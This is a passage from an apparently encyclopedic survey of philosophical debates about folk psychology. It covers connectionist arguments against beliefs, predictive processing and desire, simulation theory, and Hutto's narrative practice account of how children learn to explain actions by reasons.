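Here the x's are the sixteen digits, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, and f turns the sum into a level of activation. The output unit does the same with the four hidden activations. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false".

They trained the network on sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish, using a standard procedure that adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time to reduce errors. They stopped when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified some propositions outside the training set, such as "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

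The network stores the information that dogs have fur, but not in any one part. The code for "dogs have fur" has eight 1s, so it uses eight of the connections to each hidden unit. The code for "dogs have paws" uses six of the same eight. Any change to the weights on those connections affects the answers to several propositions at once. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask, as people do of Clouseau, whether the network used one stored proposition and not another to reach an answer.

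Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more, "fish have eggs". If the propositions had been stored as a diagram of nodes, the two versions would have differed by a single node. Instead, the networks differed in many weights throughout, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as countless others could, but these networks need not share any other feature that a modeller could describe in terms of weights and units. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine kind, about whom one can make useful generalizations, but if human memory worked like these networks, there would be no such kind.

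Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if networks of this type are the best account of human memory, and not just a description of how some other model is implemented, then nothing in people's heads is a belief in the ordinary sense. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, emphasizes this condition. He reads the eliminativist tradition as mainly offering a method for revising or abandoning psychological concepts in response to science, with conclusions about what exists coming later, if at all.

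The condition protects the argument from some objections but limits what it shows. Critics said that such a network could not grow to the size of a human memory. They also said that it would need extensive retraining to learn a single fact, whereas people can learn one from a single remark, as Henry does when someone tells him where the keys are. Ramsey and colleagues replied that their conditional claim is still true even if their networks are poor models of memory. That is correct, but if the networks are poor models, the claim poses no threat to beliefs. The fact that people easily learn one fact at a time is also evidence that human memory has something like the separable parts that the network lacks.

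Other critics suspected that the network had separable parts that were hard to see. A computer may scatter a sentence across its memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one. Forster and Saidel argued in 1994 that sufficiently sophisticated analysis can identify which pieces of stored information are causally active in such a network.

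On one proposal, the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the network's four hidden units when it receives that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these patterns do not last as beliefs do. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they seldom think about it. The belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, but Ramsey and colleagues replied that such dispositions are not separate enough. They all depend on the same weights, so one cannot contribute to Clouseau's reasoning while another does not.

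Dennett and John Heil argued instead that folk psychology never required such separate parts. This is hard to accept in Alice's case, because people do ask which of two reasons someone acted on, and a jury may need to know. Asking what she would have done without one of the desires can't always settle the question, since in this case she would have gone to the office anyway. But everyday explanations usually involve only one reason. Anna's case requires only that she would have stayed where she was if she had not thought someone was knocking, and a network without separable parts could meet that requirement. The discovery that Ramsey and colleagues imagined would therefore refute an assumption people make about beliefs, but leave open how much else they believe about beliefs is true.

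### Evidence for language-like thought

Patricia Churchland argued in her book *Neurophilosophy* (1986) that the brain contains nothing like sentences. Neurons fire at different rates and excite one another, whereas the belief that the president dislikes terrorists seems to consist of concepts in a certain order. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought she was looking at the wrong level. Someone who inspected a computer's circuits would not see the symbols of its program either, though they are there. Dennett objected that the idea of sentences in the brain came from Fodor, not from common sense, so refuting Fodor would not refute folk psychology.

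Fodor's idea has had a revival. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town* (2023), argued that research in several parts of cognitive science now supports a language of thought, meaning a system of mental symbols that combine as words do. They listed six marks of such a system:

- Its representations have separate constituents.
- A constituent keeps its identity in different roles, as "Anna" does in "Anna saw Jay" and "Jay saw Anna".
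- They attribute properties to things, as a predicate does to a subject.
- They include logical elements such as "not" and "or".
- They can enter into inferences with many other representations.
- They can stand for abstract categories and not only for appearances.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues took the fact that these features tend to occur together as evidence for a language of thought, since a system could have some of them without the others. They found the features in research on vision, on infants and animals, and on people's unreflective attitudes. In one experiment, infants about a year old saw two different objects with identical tops go behind a screen. A cup then scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible. When the infants saw which object was still behind the screen, they seemed to work out which one was in the cup, and they looked longer if it turned out to be the wrong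 one. Children this young can't yet say "one or the other" or "not that one", but this looks like reasoning from those two thoughts.

Such findings count against the view that human thought in general has no separable parts. They are weaker evidence about everyday beliefs, because many of the structures belong to the visual system, and people would not call a representation that briefly tracks a moving object a belief. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also allowed that the mind uses other formats besides a language-like one, so memories could still be stored the way Ramsey and colleagues described. Still, if thoughts do have a language-like structure, Alice's two desires could easily be separate items, and the network argument would lose much of its interest as an account of people. If they do not, Dennett's objection still applies, so evidence against a language of thought can hurt folk psychology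 less than evidence for it can help.

A more radical discovery would be that nothing in the head has content. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that basic cognition has none, and Anthony Chemero explains behaviour by how a body and its surroundings affect each other, without inner representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts that such accounts will extend to activities like planning, in which people deal with things that are not present to affect them.

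### Predictive processing and desire

The networks of 1990 cast doubt on the existence of beliefs, and a more recent theory, predictive processing, seemed to do the same for desires. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and compares the predictions with the input it receives. It can reduce a mismatch either by revising its model of the world or by acting so that the prediction comes true. On the most ambitious version of the theory, this process explains everything the mind does. A thirsty woman, on this view, reaches for a glass because her brain predicts that she will be drinking, and reaching makes the prediction correct.

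Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that belief alone never moves anyone to act. They often explain the difference between belief and desire by what should change when a state does not match the world. If Anna believes that someone is at the door and nobody is, she should change her belief. If she wants someone to be there and nobody is, her desire is not mistaken, and she has a reason to change the world by inviting someone. Predictive processing seems to replace both states with predictions. Andy Clark, in *Agency, choice, and the predictive mind*, accepted this and argued that a single construct can perform the functions of both belief and desire. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has described a "desert landscape" without goals or rewards as separate things.

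Yon, Heyes and Press objected in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that such a theory leaves too much behaviour unexplained. They hold that explaining why a rat presses a lever requires one state that tracks what is probable, such as food following the press, and another that tracks what is valuable to the rat. To illustrate the point, critics often say that an animal that wanted only to avoid surprises could sit in a dark room, correctly predicting darkness, until it starved.

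Defenders answered that animals have stubborn predictions, such as that their stomachs will be full. In the dark room this prediction soon fails, and the animal has to go out and eat to make it true. But Colin Klein pointed out that the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can move someone to drink only if she keeps it even when she finds herself thirsty and not drinking. Yet she should give it up as soon as she learns that the water is contaminated. To behave sensibly, she would need a prediction with an exception for every such case. It is much simpler to suppose that she keeps her beliefs about the world and stops wanting the water.

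Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that this dispute overlooks a division within predictive processing. The theory of stubborn predictions does lack desires, and Klein's difficulty is a serious problem for it. But since 2015 Friston and others have also used models in which an agent compares possible plans, or policies, before it acts. It scores each policy by a quantity called expected free energy, which is the sum of two terms:

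expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how much the outcomes the agent expects from the policy differ from those it prefers. Ambiguity measures how much uncertainty about the state of the world the agent expects to remain after its observations. The agent is more likely to choose the policy when the sum of risk and ambiguity is lower.

Suppose that an agent prefers seeing red to seeing blue, which the model represents as a probability of 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue. It believes that the left-hand door leads to red with probability 0.8, and the right-hand door with probability 0.2. The colours are unmistakable, so ambiguity is zero. The risk of a door is the sum, over the two colours, of

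(expected probability) × ln (expected probability ÷ preferred probability)

This comes to about 0.04 for the left-hand door and 1.36 for the right. In a simple version of the model, the agent chooses each door with a probability proportional to e raised to minus that door's score, so it takes the left-hand door about 79 times in 100. If it came to prefer blue just as strongly, it would take the right-hand door 79 times in 100, even if it still expected to find the same things behind each door.

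Junker and colleagues use a similar case to show that such an agent has desires. Their agent prefers red but lives in a world where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. The usual models store the agent's view of how the world works in two tables of numbers, called A and B, and its preferences in a third, called C. Experience can change A and B without changing C. The preferences in C guide action and do not change merely because the world fails to match them, which is how people expect desires to behave.

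The idea that these models have no desires seems to come mainly from their vocabulary. *Hierarchical Active Inference*, a modelling paper from 2018, holds that the value of an outcome is absorbed into prior beliefs and needs no separate representation. But as Junker and colleagues point out, a "belief" in these models is just a probability distribution. Whether it works as a belief or as a desire in the ordinary sense depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

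Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reached a similar conclusion about active inference, the branch of the theory that deals with action. They accepted that its mathematics has no term called desire, but argued that some of its terms represent what an agent wants and how strongly it wants it. They illustrated this with a simulated agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons. They also thought the models could make everyday explanations more precise, for instance by separating the urge for information from the urge for reward.

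Researchers still disagree about how to describe these models. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that separating belief from desire is unnecessary. He describes desire as a hierarchy of inferences, from the agent's feeling of how well things are going for it to its confidence in a particular course of action. He also thinks that desire matters mainly to animals that can put off acting. A bacterium wants nothing and moves towards food automatically, whereas a honeybee can watch another bee's dance to the end before flying off. *Active Inference* (2026), by contrast, treats the separation of belief-like from desire-like states as a virtue of the models because it makes an agent's behaviour easier to interpret.

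Krupnik explains what desire consists of and does not deny that it exists, so his view is less of a threat to folk psychology than it sounds. He does revise the everyday concept, because he reserves "desire" for deliberate and felt motivation and holds that people do many things from habit without it. If Anna walked to the door out of habit, for example, most people would still say that she wanted to see who was there.

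So predictive processing, even if true, does not at present refute the claim that people have desires, because the version without desires has trouble explaining behaviour and the version that explains it better includes something very like them. It is less clear that predictive processing has room for propositional attitudes, which are beliefs and desires with definite contents. *Folk psychology and the Bayesian brain*, by the philosopher Joe Dewhurst, separates the psychology of these attitudes from people's wider ways of talking about minds, and finds more tension between predictive processing and the first. The agent that prefers red only needs probabilities attached to two colours, but many different views through the peephole would satisfy Anna's desire to know who is at the door. A model of her would have to represent what those views have in common, and separate tables for expectations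 and preferences are not enough to do that.

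## Simulation theory: using one's own mind as the model

Churchland's charges, and most of the replies to them, presuppose that people understand one another by means of a theory. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed that people mostly do without one and use their own minds as models of other people's. Alvin Goldman developed the idea from 1989 onwards, and it became known as simulation theory. Davies (1994) notes in *The Mental Simulation Debate* that R. G. Collingwood and others had discussed the idea earlier, when they asked whether historians could use the methods of natural science.

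### Two travellers who miss their flights

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, told students about Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees, who share a limousine to the airport to catch different flights scheduled for the same time. A traffic jam makes them thirty minutes late. Mr. Crane learns that his flight left on time, and Mr. Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Asked who was more upset, 96 per cent of the students chose Mr. Tees.

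Both men have missed their planes, and both expected to, so Tees has not had the greater disappointment. Goldman made the story a standard illustration of simulation. On his view, a student could reach the answer like this:

1. She imagines being Tees. She takes on, in imagination, his desire to be on the plane and his belief that it left five minutes ago.
2. These pretend states go into the mental processes that would produce her own reaction if she really were late.
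3. The processes produce something like frustration. When she repeats the exercise for Crane, the feeling is weaker.
4. She holds back what would normally follow, such as snapping at the airline's staff.
5. She attributes the result to the travellers, and concludes that Tees is more upset.

She can predict what Tees will do in the same way, by feeding his beliefs and desires into her own decision-making. If she decides, in imagination, to ask for a seat on the next flight, she expects Tees to ask for one. Simulationists describe this as running one's decision-making "off-line", because it is not connected, as it usually is, to the systems that control action. The process may be unconscious, so that she is aware only of the prediction.

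Kahneman and Tversky were instead asking why Tees should be more upset. They suggested that each man tests in his mind how close he came to catching his flight, and that arriving five minutes earlier is easier to imagine than avoiding a thirty-minute delay. Their result does not show whether the students reached their answer by simulating the two men or simply by knowing that people mind a near miss more.

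Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, opposed simulation theory but explained its appeal with a comparison. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or she can put a model in a wind tunnel and watch. Imagining the model in the tunnel would not help unless she already knew a lot about planes. Imagining a person can help without such knowledge, because she can use her own mind for the experiment.

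According to Goldman, such an experiment succeeds only if the process in the simulator is relevantly similar to the process in the other person and starts from relevantly similar states. The simulator does not have to know how the process works. If Tees is secretly relieved because he is afraid of flying, the student will misjudge how he feels, but only because she started from the wrong inputs.

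People can also use simulation to explain what someone has already done. Suppose a stranger in a restaurant addresses you in a foreign language. You try out beliefs and desires that would lead you to do the same. Perhaps he wants to ask something and thinks you speak only that language, or perhaps he wants to impress you or make you laugh. If he looks dour, you can drop the idea that he wants to make you laugh. Often several explanations remain, and Gordon thought that people then choose the one that requires the least pretending, meaning the one closest to how they themselves see the world. This rule is sensible only when the people involved are alike.

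### Goldman: recognizing one's own states

Goldman's version depends on introspection. After the student produces a pretend state, she has to notice it, classify it as frustration, and judge that Tees is in the same kind of state. So she must already have the concept of frustration and be able to apply it to herself. Goldman concluded that people understand mental concepts mainly from their own case, and he suggested that mental states have qualities people can detect by introspection. This is plausible for frustration but much less so for the belief that a plane has left, which does not seem to feel like anything.

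Critics have often called this the old argument from analogy, which generalizes from one's own case. A simulationist can answer that the student doesn't need the premise that other people resemble her. Barker, in *Computer Modeling and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, points out that this premise is part of simulation theory, where it explains why the method works. The person using the method need not have thought about it.

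### Gordon: looking at the world instead of inward

Gordon denied that simulation requires introspection. He imagined hearing footsteps in his basement and asking himself, "What shall I do now?" He could answer by thinking about burglars and telephones, without examining his own mind. He treated self-knowledge similarly, following the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you believe that Neptune has rings, you consider whether it does. If you conclude that it does, you say that you believe it.

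Gordon proposed that attributing a belief to someone else amounts to asserting something within a simulation of that person. Someone who says "Smith believes that Dewey won the election" is, in short form, inviting the listener to join in simulating Smith and then asserting, within the simulation, that Dewey won. On this account, people can simulate before they have any concept of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* adds that small children first say "I want this one" just to get the thing. Since the sentence also happens to be true of them, it gives them a way to start describing their own minds.

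More recently, Gordon (2025) argued in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* that people usually do not need to think about minds. When a woman steps aside because there is a puddle in her path, the puddle explains what she did. Gordon suggests that the observer's brain makes sense of her action using its own system for planning actions, and by default keeps whatever the observer takes to be the facts. It corrects these only when something does not fit, much as digital video stores only what has changed since the last frame.

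Suppose a man looking at his phone walks straight into a puddle. An observer represents the man's ignorance by keeping the fact of the puddle out of the planning the observer uses to understand him. To represent a false belief, the observer also has to add a pretend fact, such as that the path is dry. Knowledge is the easiest to represent, because the observer leaves the facts as they are.

Perner (1994), in *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, raised a difficulty for Gordon's earlier proposal. Someone who simulates Smith by saying that Dewey won might be representing Smith as believing this or as only pretending it. The simulator can't tell which from the simulation itself, so they have to decide beforehand, and Perner thought this requires some theory.

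Davies had a different worry, about what makes belief sentences true. When Smith says "I believe that penguins waddle" and someone else says "Smith believes that penguins waddle", both should be true in exactly the same circumstances. Gordon explained what speakers do when they say such things but not what those circumstances are. It is also not obvious how his account applies to "If Smith believes that Dewey won, he is mistaken", since the speaker does not assert that Smith believes this. Davies thought that this last problem might have a solution. These are objections to Gordon's account of what belief sentences mean, and he could still be right about how people make predictions even if that account is wrong.

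### Heal: thinking about the same subject matter

Suppose Sven believes all Italians like pasta, and then hears that Maria is Italian. To predict what he will conclude about her, you think about Italians and pasta, and hardly about Sven. Perner discusses this example and also mentions a chess master's advice to forget one's opponent and attend to the position on the board.

Heal's version centres on cases like these. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, held that the ability to think about other people's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about what those thoughts are about. She compared it with thinking about possibilities. Wondering what would follow if it rained uses the same ability as judging that it is raining, with some added sophistication. Nobody supposes that people have one theory for what is actual and a separate one for what is possible. Heal thought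 her claim concerned how human abilities depend on one another, not brain mechanisms, and that philosophers could settle much of it by reflection.

Her version covers less than the other two. It applies best where one thought gives a reason for another, as with Sven, or where beliefs and desires give a reason to act. The students' judgment about Tees falls outside these cases, because you can't learn how much it hurts to miss a plane by five minutes just by thinking about flight schedules.

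### Why there may be no need for a store of laws

The main argument for simulation theory is its economy. Suppose you predict that a man who has lost his credit card will report it. A theory-theorist would say you rely on something like Churchland's law about desire, plus a clause covering anything he might dislike about reporting the loss. But you would hardly consult such a law to predict what you would do if you lost your own card. You would just consider what to do. Simulationists see no reason to think you need the law for anyone else, since your own reasoning already follows whatever pattern it describes. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we don't need to store information about what makes people tick, because "We just do the ticking for them."

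Stich and Nichols replied that simulation needs extra machinery to supply the pretend inputs, to keep the decision from turning into action, and to interpret the result as a prediction about someone else. Theory-theory may not need additional machinery, because people must already be able to apply stored knowledge to things they cannot simulate, such as falling rocks. Stich and Nichols thought that neither side could gain much by appealing to simplicity until someone built working models to compare. Gordon's later appeal to the brain's need to save energy makes the argument from simplicity more specific, but evolution does not always produce the most efficient design.

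Goldman and Gordon also argued that nobody had stated the supposed laws accurately, and that small children could hardly have learned them. Davies noted that the comparison with grammar answers both arguments, as did Stich and Nichols.

Heal had a better argument, about relevance. Whether Anna goes to the door when she hears a knock may depend on whether she is expecting a parcel, has left the bath running, or remembers that the children upstairs like to knock and run away. Almost anything she knows could matter. A theory that predicted her decision would have to specify which facts matter and when, and people who have tried to write down such principles have found it extremely hard. The theory-theorist has to suppose that every child tacitly knows them. For the simulationist, the neighbour predicting Anna's decision only has to be able to take relevant facts into account in his own thinking,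 which he does all the time. The argument doesn't exclude theory altogether, though, since he might still need a theory to work out what Anna knows.

Simulationists thought their view also defeated eliminativism by removing its first premise. Gordon and Goldman argued that if people understand one another without a theory, there is no theory that could be false. Stich and Nichols thought that this account, if right, would have "pulled the rug out from under the eliminativists".

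An inherited theory of mind could be false, but Barker argues that the principles implicit in simulation could not be radically mistaken, because a simulator relies on how human minds actually work. Whether this makes beliefs safe from elimination is a separate question.

### Does simulation collapse into theory?

Daniel Dennett doubted that simulation was a real alternative to using a theory. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he wrote that if he pretended to be a suspension bridge and asked himself what he would do when the wind blew, his answer would depend on how much he knew about the engineering of bridges. He asked why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. Goldman's distinction answers this, because Dennett can simulate a bridge only by relying on what he knows about bridges, but he can simulate another person's thinking by using his own mind.

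A subtler form of the objection is that someone who simulates others may still know the theory tacitly. Davies, developing a suggestion of Evans's, holds that a person tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its principles, a separate part of him does causally what the principle does logically. Judgments that depend on the same principle should then change or disappear together. Suppose that one part of the neighbour's decision-making leads him from wanting something, and believing that an action would achieve it, to deciding on that action. When he simulates other people, the same part produces his predictions about them. If it were damaged, all of those predictions would go wrong together, just as if he had forgotten Churchland's law about desire, so by Davies's definition he tacitly knows that law.

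Heal developed the point by imagining that you could unhook your heart, feed it pretend inputs, and observe what it did. If you heard that a man had climbed three flights of stairs, the answer "120 beats per minute" would come to mind. Your heart's size, layout and muscle resilience would each affect a whole class of your answers, as the axioms of a theory of hearts would. Heal concluded that you would have a tacit theory of hearts simply because you had a heart you could use in this way. The theory would be unusual, since you could not forget part of it, and it would have to be true as long as other hearts were like yours.

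Davies tried to block the collapse by looking at what the simulator thinks about. If the neighbour imagines "I believe that someone knocked" and moves to "I will go to the door", his thoughts are about mental states and actions, and a mechanism that links them could well embody a theory of mind. If he instead adopts the belief in imagination, his thought is just that someone knocked, and a mechanism that links thoughts about knocks and doors does not embody any principle about minds. Heal answered that the neighbour still has to begin with a thought about Anna's mind and end with another, or he would confuse her with himself. The pattern that connects these two thoughts is what counts as evidence of a tacit theory.

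*Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003) finds little risk that simulation collapses into theory when people simulate reasoning about what is true, but a great risk when they simulate decisions, provided that actions come from beliefs and desires, as Hume's followers say. The two cases might differ because only the second needs a rule about minds. The step from Sven's premises to his conclusion follows a rule about Italians and pasta, or about logic, while the step from wanting and believing to acting is what Churchland's law describes.

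A stricter definition of "theory" also keeps the two accounts apart. Goldman suggested that a theory must consist of information about causal laws. Stich and Nichols counted any stored body of information as a theory, provided it was outside the decision-making system. Fodor had told them he thought decision-making itself relied on a tacit theory of how to decide. They agreed that even if he was right, simulation theory would be correct if people predicted one another by running this system off-line.

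The location of the information makes a practical difference. If people predict others with their own decision-making, someone who starts making decisions differently should also start predicting others differently, whereas a separate theory could stay the same. Davies and Stone, in *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse*, also resisted the conclusion that the two accounts are the same. Heal, however, doubted that anything important in the philosophy of mind depended on where the information was.

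Heal's own reply to the collapse argument was to treat the dispute as one about abilities. If thinking about Sven's thoughts is an extension of thinking about pasta, it cannot also be a separate ability that rests on its own body of knowledge, however one defines tacit knowledge. She added that the collapse argument assumes there is a theory that people could know and that yields specific predictions about what someone will think or do. The problem of relevance gives some reason to doubt that such a theory exists.

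### Mixed accounts

Few simulationists claimed that people use only simulation. Goldman accepted that people often rely on generalizations from experience, as when a man's colleagues know that he is always late. Heal was willing to grant that people know some general truths about minds, for instance that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. She denied only that they have a theory that would let them work out what particular beliefs and desires will lead to.

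Theory-theorists have made concessions as well. Perner thought that simulation was almost unavoidable for some tasks. To predict whether another English speaker will find a sentence grammatical, for example, you consult your own sense of grammar. He called this content simulation, because the simulator works out what someone thinks by following the subject matter. He was more doubtful about attitude simulation, which is meant to reveal whether the person knows, believes, fears or only imagines something. It works for some emotions. Someone who imagines a seedy-looking stranger following her down a dark alley may feel her heart beat faster. But imagining that the chocolate is in the cupboard does not give the simulator knowledge or a belief to classify. Perner also thought that experiments with children counted against simulation in such tasks.

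Mixed accounts are now common. Perner came to defend one, as did Stich and Nichols. In their reply to Heal, *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols argued that it was pointless to ask which side had won, and that researchers should find out which of the many proposed processes people use for which tasks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some apparent mixtures really belong to one side. Gordon, for example, accepts that people have theories about what is in minds, but holds that nobody could understand these theories without being able to simulate.

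The judgment about Tees could easily involve both methods. The student has to know that a man who hears that his plane has just left will normally believe it, and that what he then feels is a kind of upset. She may get this from general knowledge about minds, and use her imagination to find out how much worse it feels to miss a plane by five minutes than by thirty. If so, she has a theory of mind, though a much smaller one than Churchland thought people had.

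## Narrative practice: learning to give reasons through stories

Theory-theorists and simulationists mostly discuss someone who observes or hears about another person and tries to work out what is in that person's mind. The philosopher Daniel Hutto thinks this is the wrong place to start. If Anna's neighbour wants to know why she went to the door, he can ask her, and she will probably tell him. Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis is an account of how people learn to give and understand such answers.

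### What children know before they know stories

In *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, Hutto uses "folk psychology" to mean only the practice of making sense of actions by the reasons for them. A reason, in his minimal sense, is a belief and a desire whose contents fit together. Someone can understand beliefs and desires separately without understanding reasons. For example, a two-year-old may know that a man likes yoghurt and expect him to take some. But if he eats it for breakfast because he wants to be healthy and believes yoghurt will make him healthy, the child does not yet understand why he eats it.

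Hutto lists four things a person needs in order to explain actions by reasons:

- a practical grasp of belief, desire and the other attitudes
- the ability to represent their contents
- an understanding of how the attitudes combine with one another, and with perception and emotion
- the ability to apply all this to particular people, allowing for their character, history and circumstances

His hypothesis concerns how children learn to combine the attitudes and to apply them to particular people. He assumes that they already have the concepts of belief and desire, whose origin he explains separately. He compares such a child to a cook who has all the ingredients for a cake but no instructions for mixing them. He thinks many children who pass the false-belief task are in this position, because the task tests only whether they understand that someone can be mistaken.

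Children also bring some social abilities to their first stories. They can attend to something together with an adult, respond to other people's feelings, and to some degree imagine being someone else.

Hutto's core claim in *Folk Psychological Narratives* (2008) is that children learn the basic structure of folk psychology, and how and when to use it, through direct encounters with stories about people who act for reasons. He calls this the normal route, which leaves room for unusual ones.

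### What "Little Red Riding Hood" teaches

Hutto's example is the psychologist Angeline Lillard's summary of "Little Red Riding Hood". Red Riding Hood hears that her grandmother is sick. She wants to make her feel better and thinks a basket of treats will help, so she carries one through the woods to her grandmother's house.

Little Red Riding Hood goes into the woods because she wants her grandmother to recover and believes that treats will help. If she had not cared whether her grandmother recovered, or had thought that treats would make her worse, she would have left the basket at home. A child can follow this without hearing anything like Churchland's law that people do what they believe will get them what they want.

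The same pattern then recurs with different contents. Red Riding Hood sees the wolf in bed and falsely believes it is her grandmother. When she realizes her mistake, she is frightened, and she runs away because she knows wolves can hurt people. The wolf chases her because it wants to eat her. The child hearing the story has met a false belief, a perception that corrects it, an emotion, and a second character with a conflicting aim. The child has also seen that personality affects what people do, since a less caring girl might have stayed at home.

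Hutto points out that the pattern would still be visible if one replaced "wants", "thinks" and the other mental verbs with meaningless symbols, because the same symbols would keep appearing together just before someone acted. He thinks that brains are good at picking up such patterns, and that this one is simpler than the grammatical patterns that modest neural networks have learned. The examples already contain what the child has to learn.

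Adults help children understand stories by putting on voices, acting out the characters' reactions and hinting at motives that the text leaves out. They also stop to ask questions such as "Why do you think she did that?" and correct the answers, so the child practises giving reasons as well as hearing them. Hutto gives this account in answer to Goldman's remark that few children have mothers who utter platitudes about the mind.

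In *Folk Psychological Narratives*, a review of Hutto's book, Tollefsen doubted that the stories themselves teach much. She found that the children's books on her shelves describe what Curious George does but mostly leave the reader to work out why. She argued that if an adult has to supply the reasons, children learn about reasons from people rather than from texts.

She may well be right about the books, but Hutto can accept most of what she says, because he also counts gossip, autobiography and casual conversation about why people acted as narratives. This broad definition makes his hypothesis harder to test, since it would be difficult to find a child who had heard no narratives in this sense.

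Tollefsen also doubted that most children have attentive adults who regularly read with them, and Hutto admits that he has no precise data on how many such stories children hear. A 2010 review of *Folk Psychological Narratives* in *Grazer Philosophische Studien* distinguished two versions of Hutto's claim. Theory-theorists and simulationists can accept the weaker version, that stories help children to understand people. Hutto makes the stronger claim that stories are the normal route to this understanding and that children need no theory or simulation in addition. The reviewers found no evidence for the stronger claim, and only studies of language, training and culture could provide it.

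The reviewers also suspected that Hutto's account is circular, since a child who did not already know how beliefs and desires interact might not be able to make sense of Red Riding Hood's journey. Hutto replies that the child needs only a practical grasp of each attitude and some imagination. That seems enough for a story as explicit as Lillard's summary, but it is less clear that it is enough for Curious George.

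### Asking instead of guessing

Hutto thinks that people explain one another by reasons less often than philosophers suppose. In most everyday encounters, people know what to expect from established roles and rules. They wonder about reasons when somebody does something odd, which is when their guesses are least reliable. Anna's neighbour can easily guess why she went to the door, but he hardly needs to. If she had climbed out of the window, he would need an explanation and would probably guess wrong.

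According to Hutto, the best way to learn why someone acted is to ask them. Suppose a man walks out of a party and later tells a friend that he thought the host had insulted him. If the friend knows the host well and finds this hard to believe, she can ask what the host said, and he can address what puzzles her. People sometimes lie about their reasons or misunderstand them, but Hutto claims only that asking is much more reliable than speculating from a distance, with or without a theory or simulation.

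On this view, people explain actions mainly to make them intelligible and to justify them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hutto and Ravenscroft add that such explanations are not predictions in reverse. Once the man has told the friend why he left, she may understand completely, though she could never have predicted that he would leave.

Hutto retells Sellars's story of Jones to fit this view. In his version, people already describe aloud how they made their plans and why they carried them out. Jones, a good listener rather than a genius, hears so many of these accounts that he learns what it is to act for a reason. He can then use this understanding to speculate about people who have not explained themselves.

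### Whether the child has learned a theory

Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, argue that Hutto's account risks becoming a form of theory-theory. Hutto says that children acquire a practical skill, knowing how to make sense of people. But he also says that they learn how beliefs and desires relate to each other, to emotions and to circumstances. To Overgaard and Michael, this sounds like knowing general facts about minds. Some philosophers also doubt that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts.

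Theory-theorists' best argument is that real life never exactly repeats a story. A girl who had only memorized "Little Red Riding Hood" would not understand why her brother was looking for his shoes in the wrong cupboard. To use the story, she must have learned something general about minds from it, which is the kind of knowledge theory-theorists say she has.

Hutto had already answered part of this objection. He agrees with Lewis that people understand mental words partly by knowing how they fit together, but he denies that everything with such a structure is a theory. Chess and cricket have rules, and a player has to know how they fit together, yet neither game is a theory. He points out that children understand desire before belief, and understand both before they understand reasons, so these concepts cannot get their whole meaning from their relations to one another.

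The comparison with games shows that a set of rules need not be a theory, but it does not explain how the girl understands her brother. Hutto explains this by appealing to neural networks that treat a new case according to its similarity to familiar ones. Ramsey and colleagues built a simple example of how this might work, a network that classified some new propositions correctly without a separately stored rule. The girl could likewise understand her brother because his mistake resembles Red Riding Hood's, without having formulated a principle about false beliefs.

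This reply seems to me to be adequate against the claim that she must have stored general principles.

She may still have a theory in Stich and Nichols's looser sense, which covers any stored body of information about minds.

Hutto's further objection does not depend on what counts as a theory. Theory-theorists state a principle about belief and desire, add "other things being equal", and say little about how anyone knows when other things are equal. Knowing this is most of the skill, and stories give a child practice in it by showing, for instance, that a suspicious character will take an innocent remark badly. Heal's argument about relevance raised much the same difficulty.

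As evidence, Hutto cites autistic people who have learned rules about other minds by heart and seem to calculate what others think. One of them, Temple Grandin, compared herself to an anthropologist on Mars. Hutto concludes that knowing the rules is different from having the ordinary skill. This evidence is weak because he concedes that such feelings of estrangement have deeper roots, so a lack of narrative practice may not explain the difference. The example also suggests that some people do understand others by using a theory.

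### Attributions that shape minds

People who learn to explain themselves to others may also become easier to explain. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, argues that this is the main point of folk psychology, which people use primarily to form and regulate their minds according to shared norms, and only secondarily to find out what is in them. The norms cover what to believe on given evidence, what to want given one's needs, and what to do given one's beliefs and desires.

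McGeer models everyday mental-state attribution on chess. A beginner learns to make her own play follow the rules and strategies of the game, and as she improves she comes to see what other players are trying to do. She can read their moves because they have trained themselves in the same way. If her opponent moves a rook diagonally, she tells him that he can't do that, or finds out that she has misunderstood the rules, rather than revising her theory of rooks.

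McGeer thinks people treat puzzling thoughts and actions the same way. They ask "How could you believe that, given the evidence?" and expect an explanation, an excuse or a change of mind. She explains self-knowledge similarly. Like Gordon, she thinks people usually say what they believe by considering the world, not by looking inward. She adds that Anna's answer about her own beliefs has authority because Anna is making up her mind and taking responsibility for the result.

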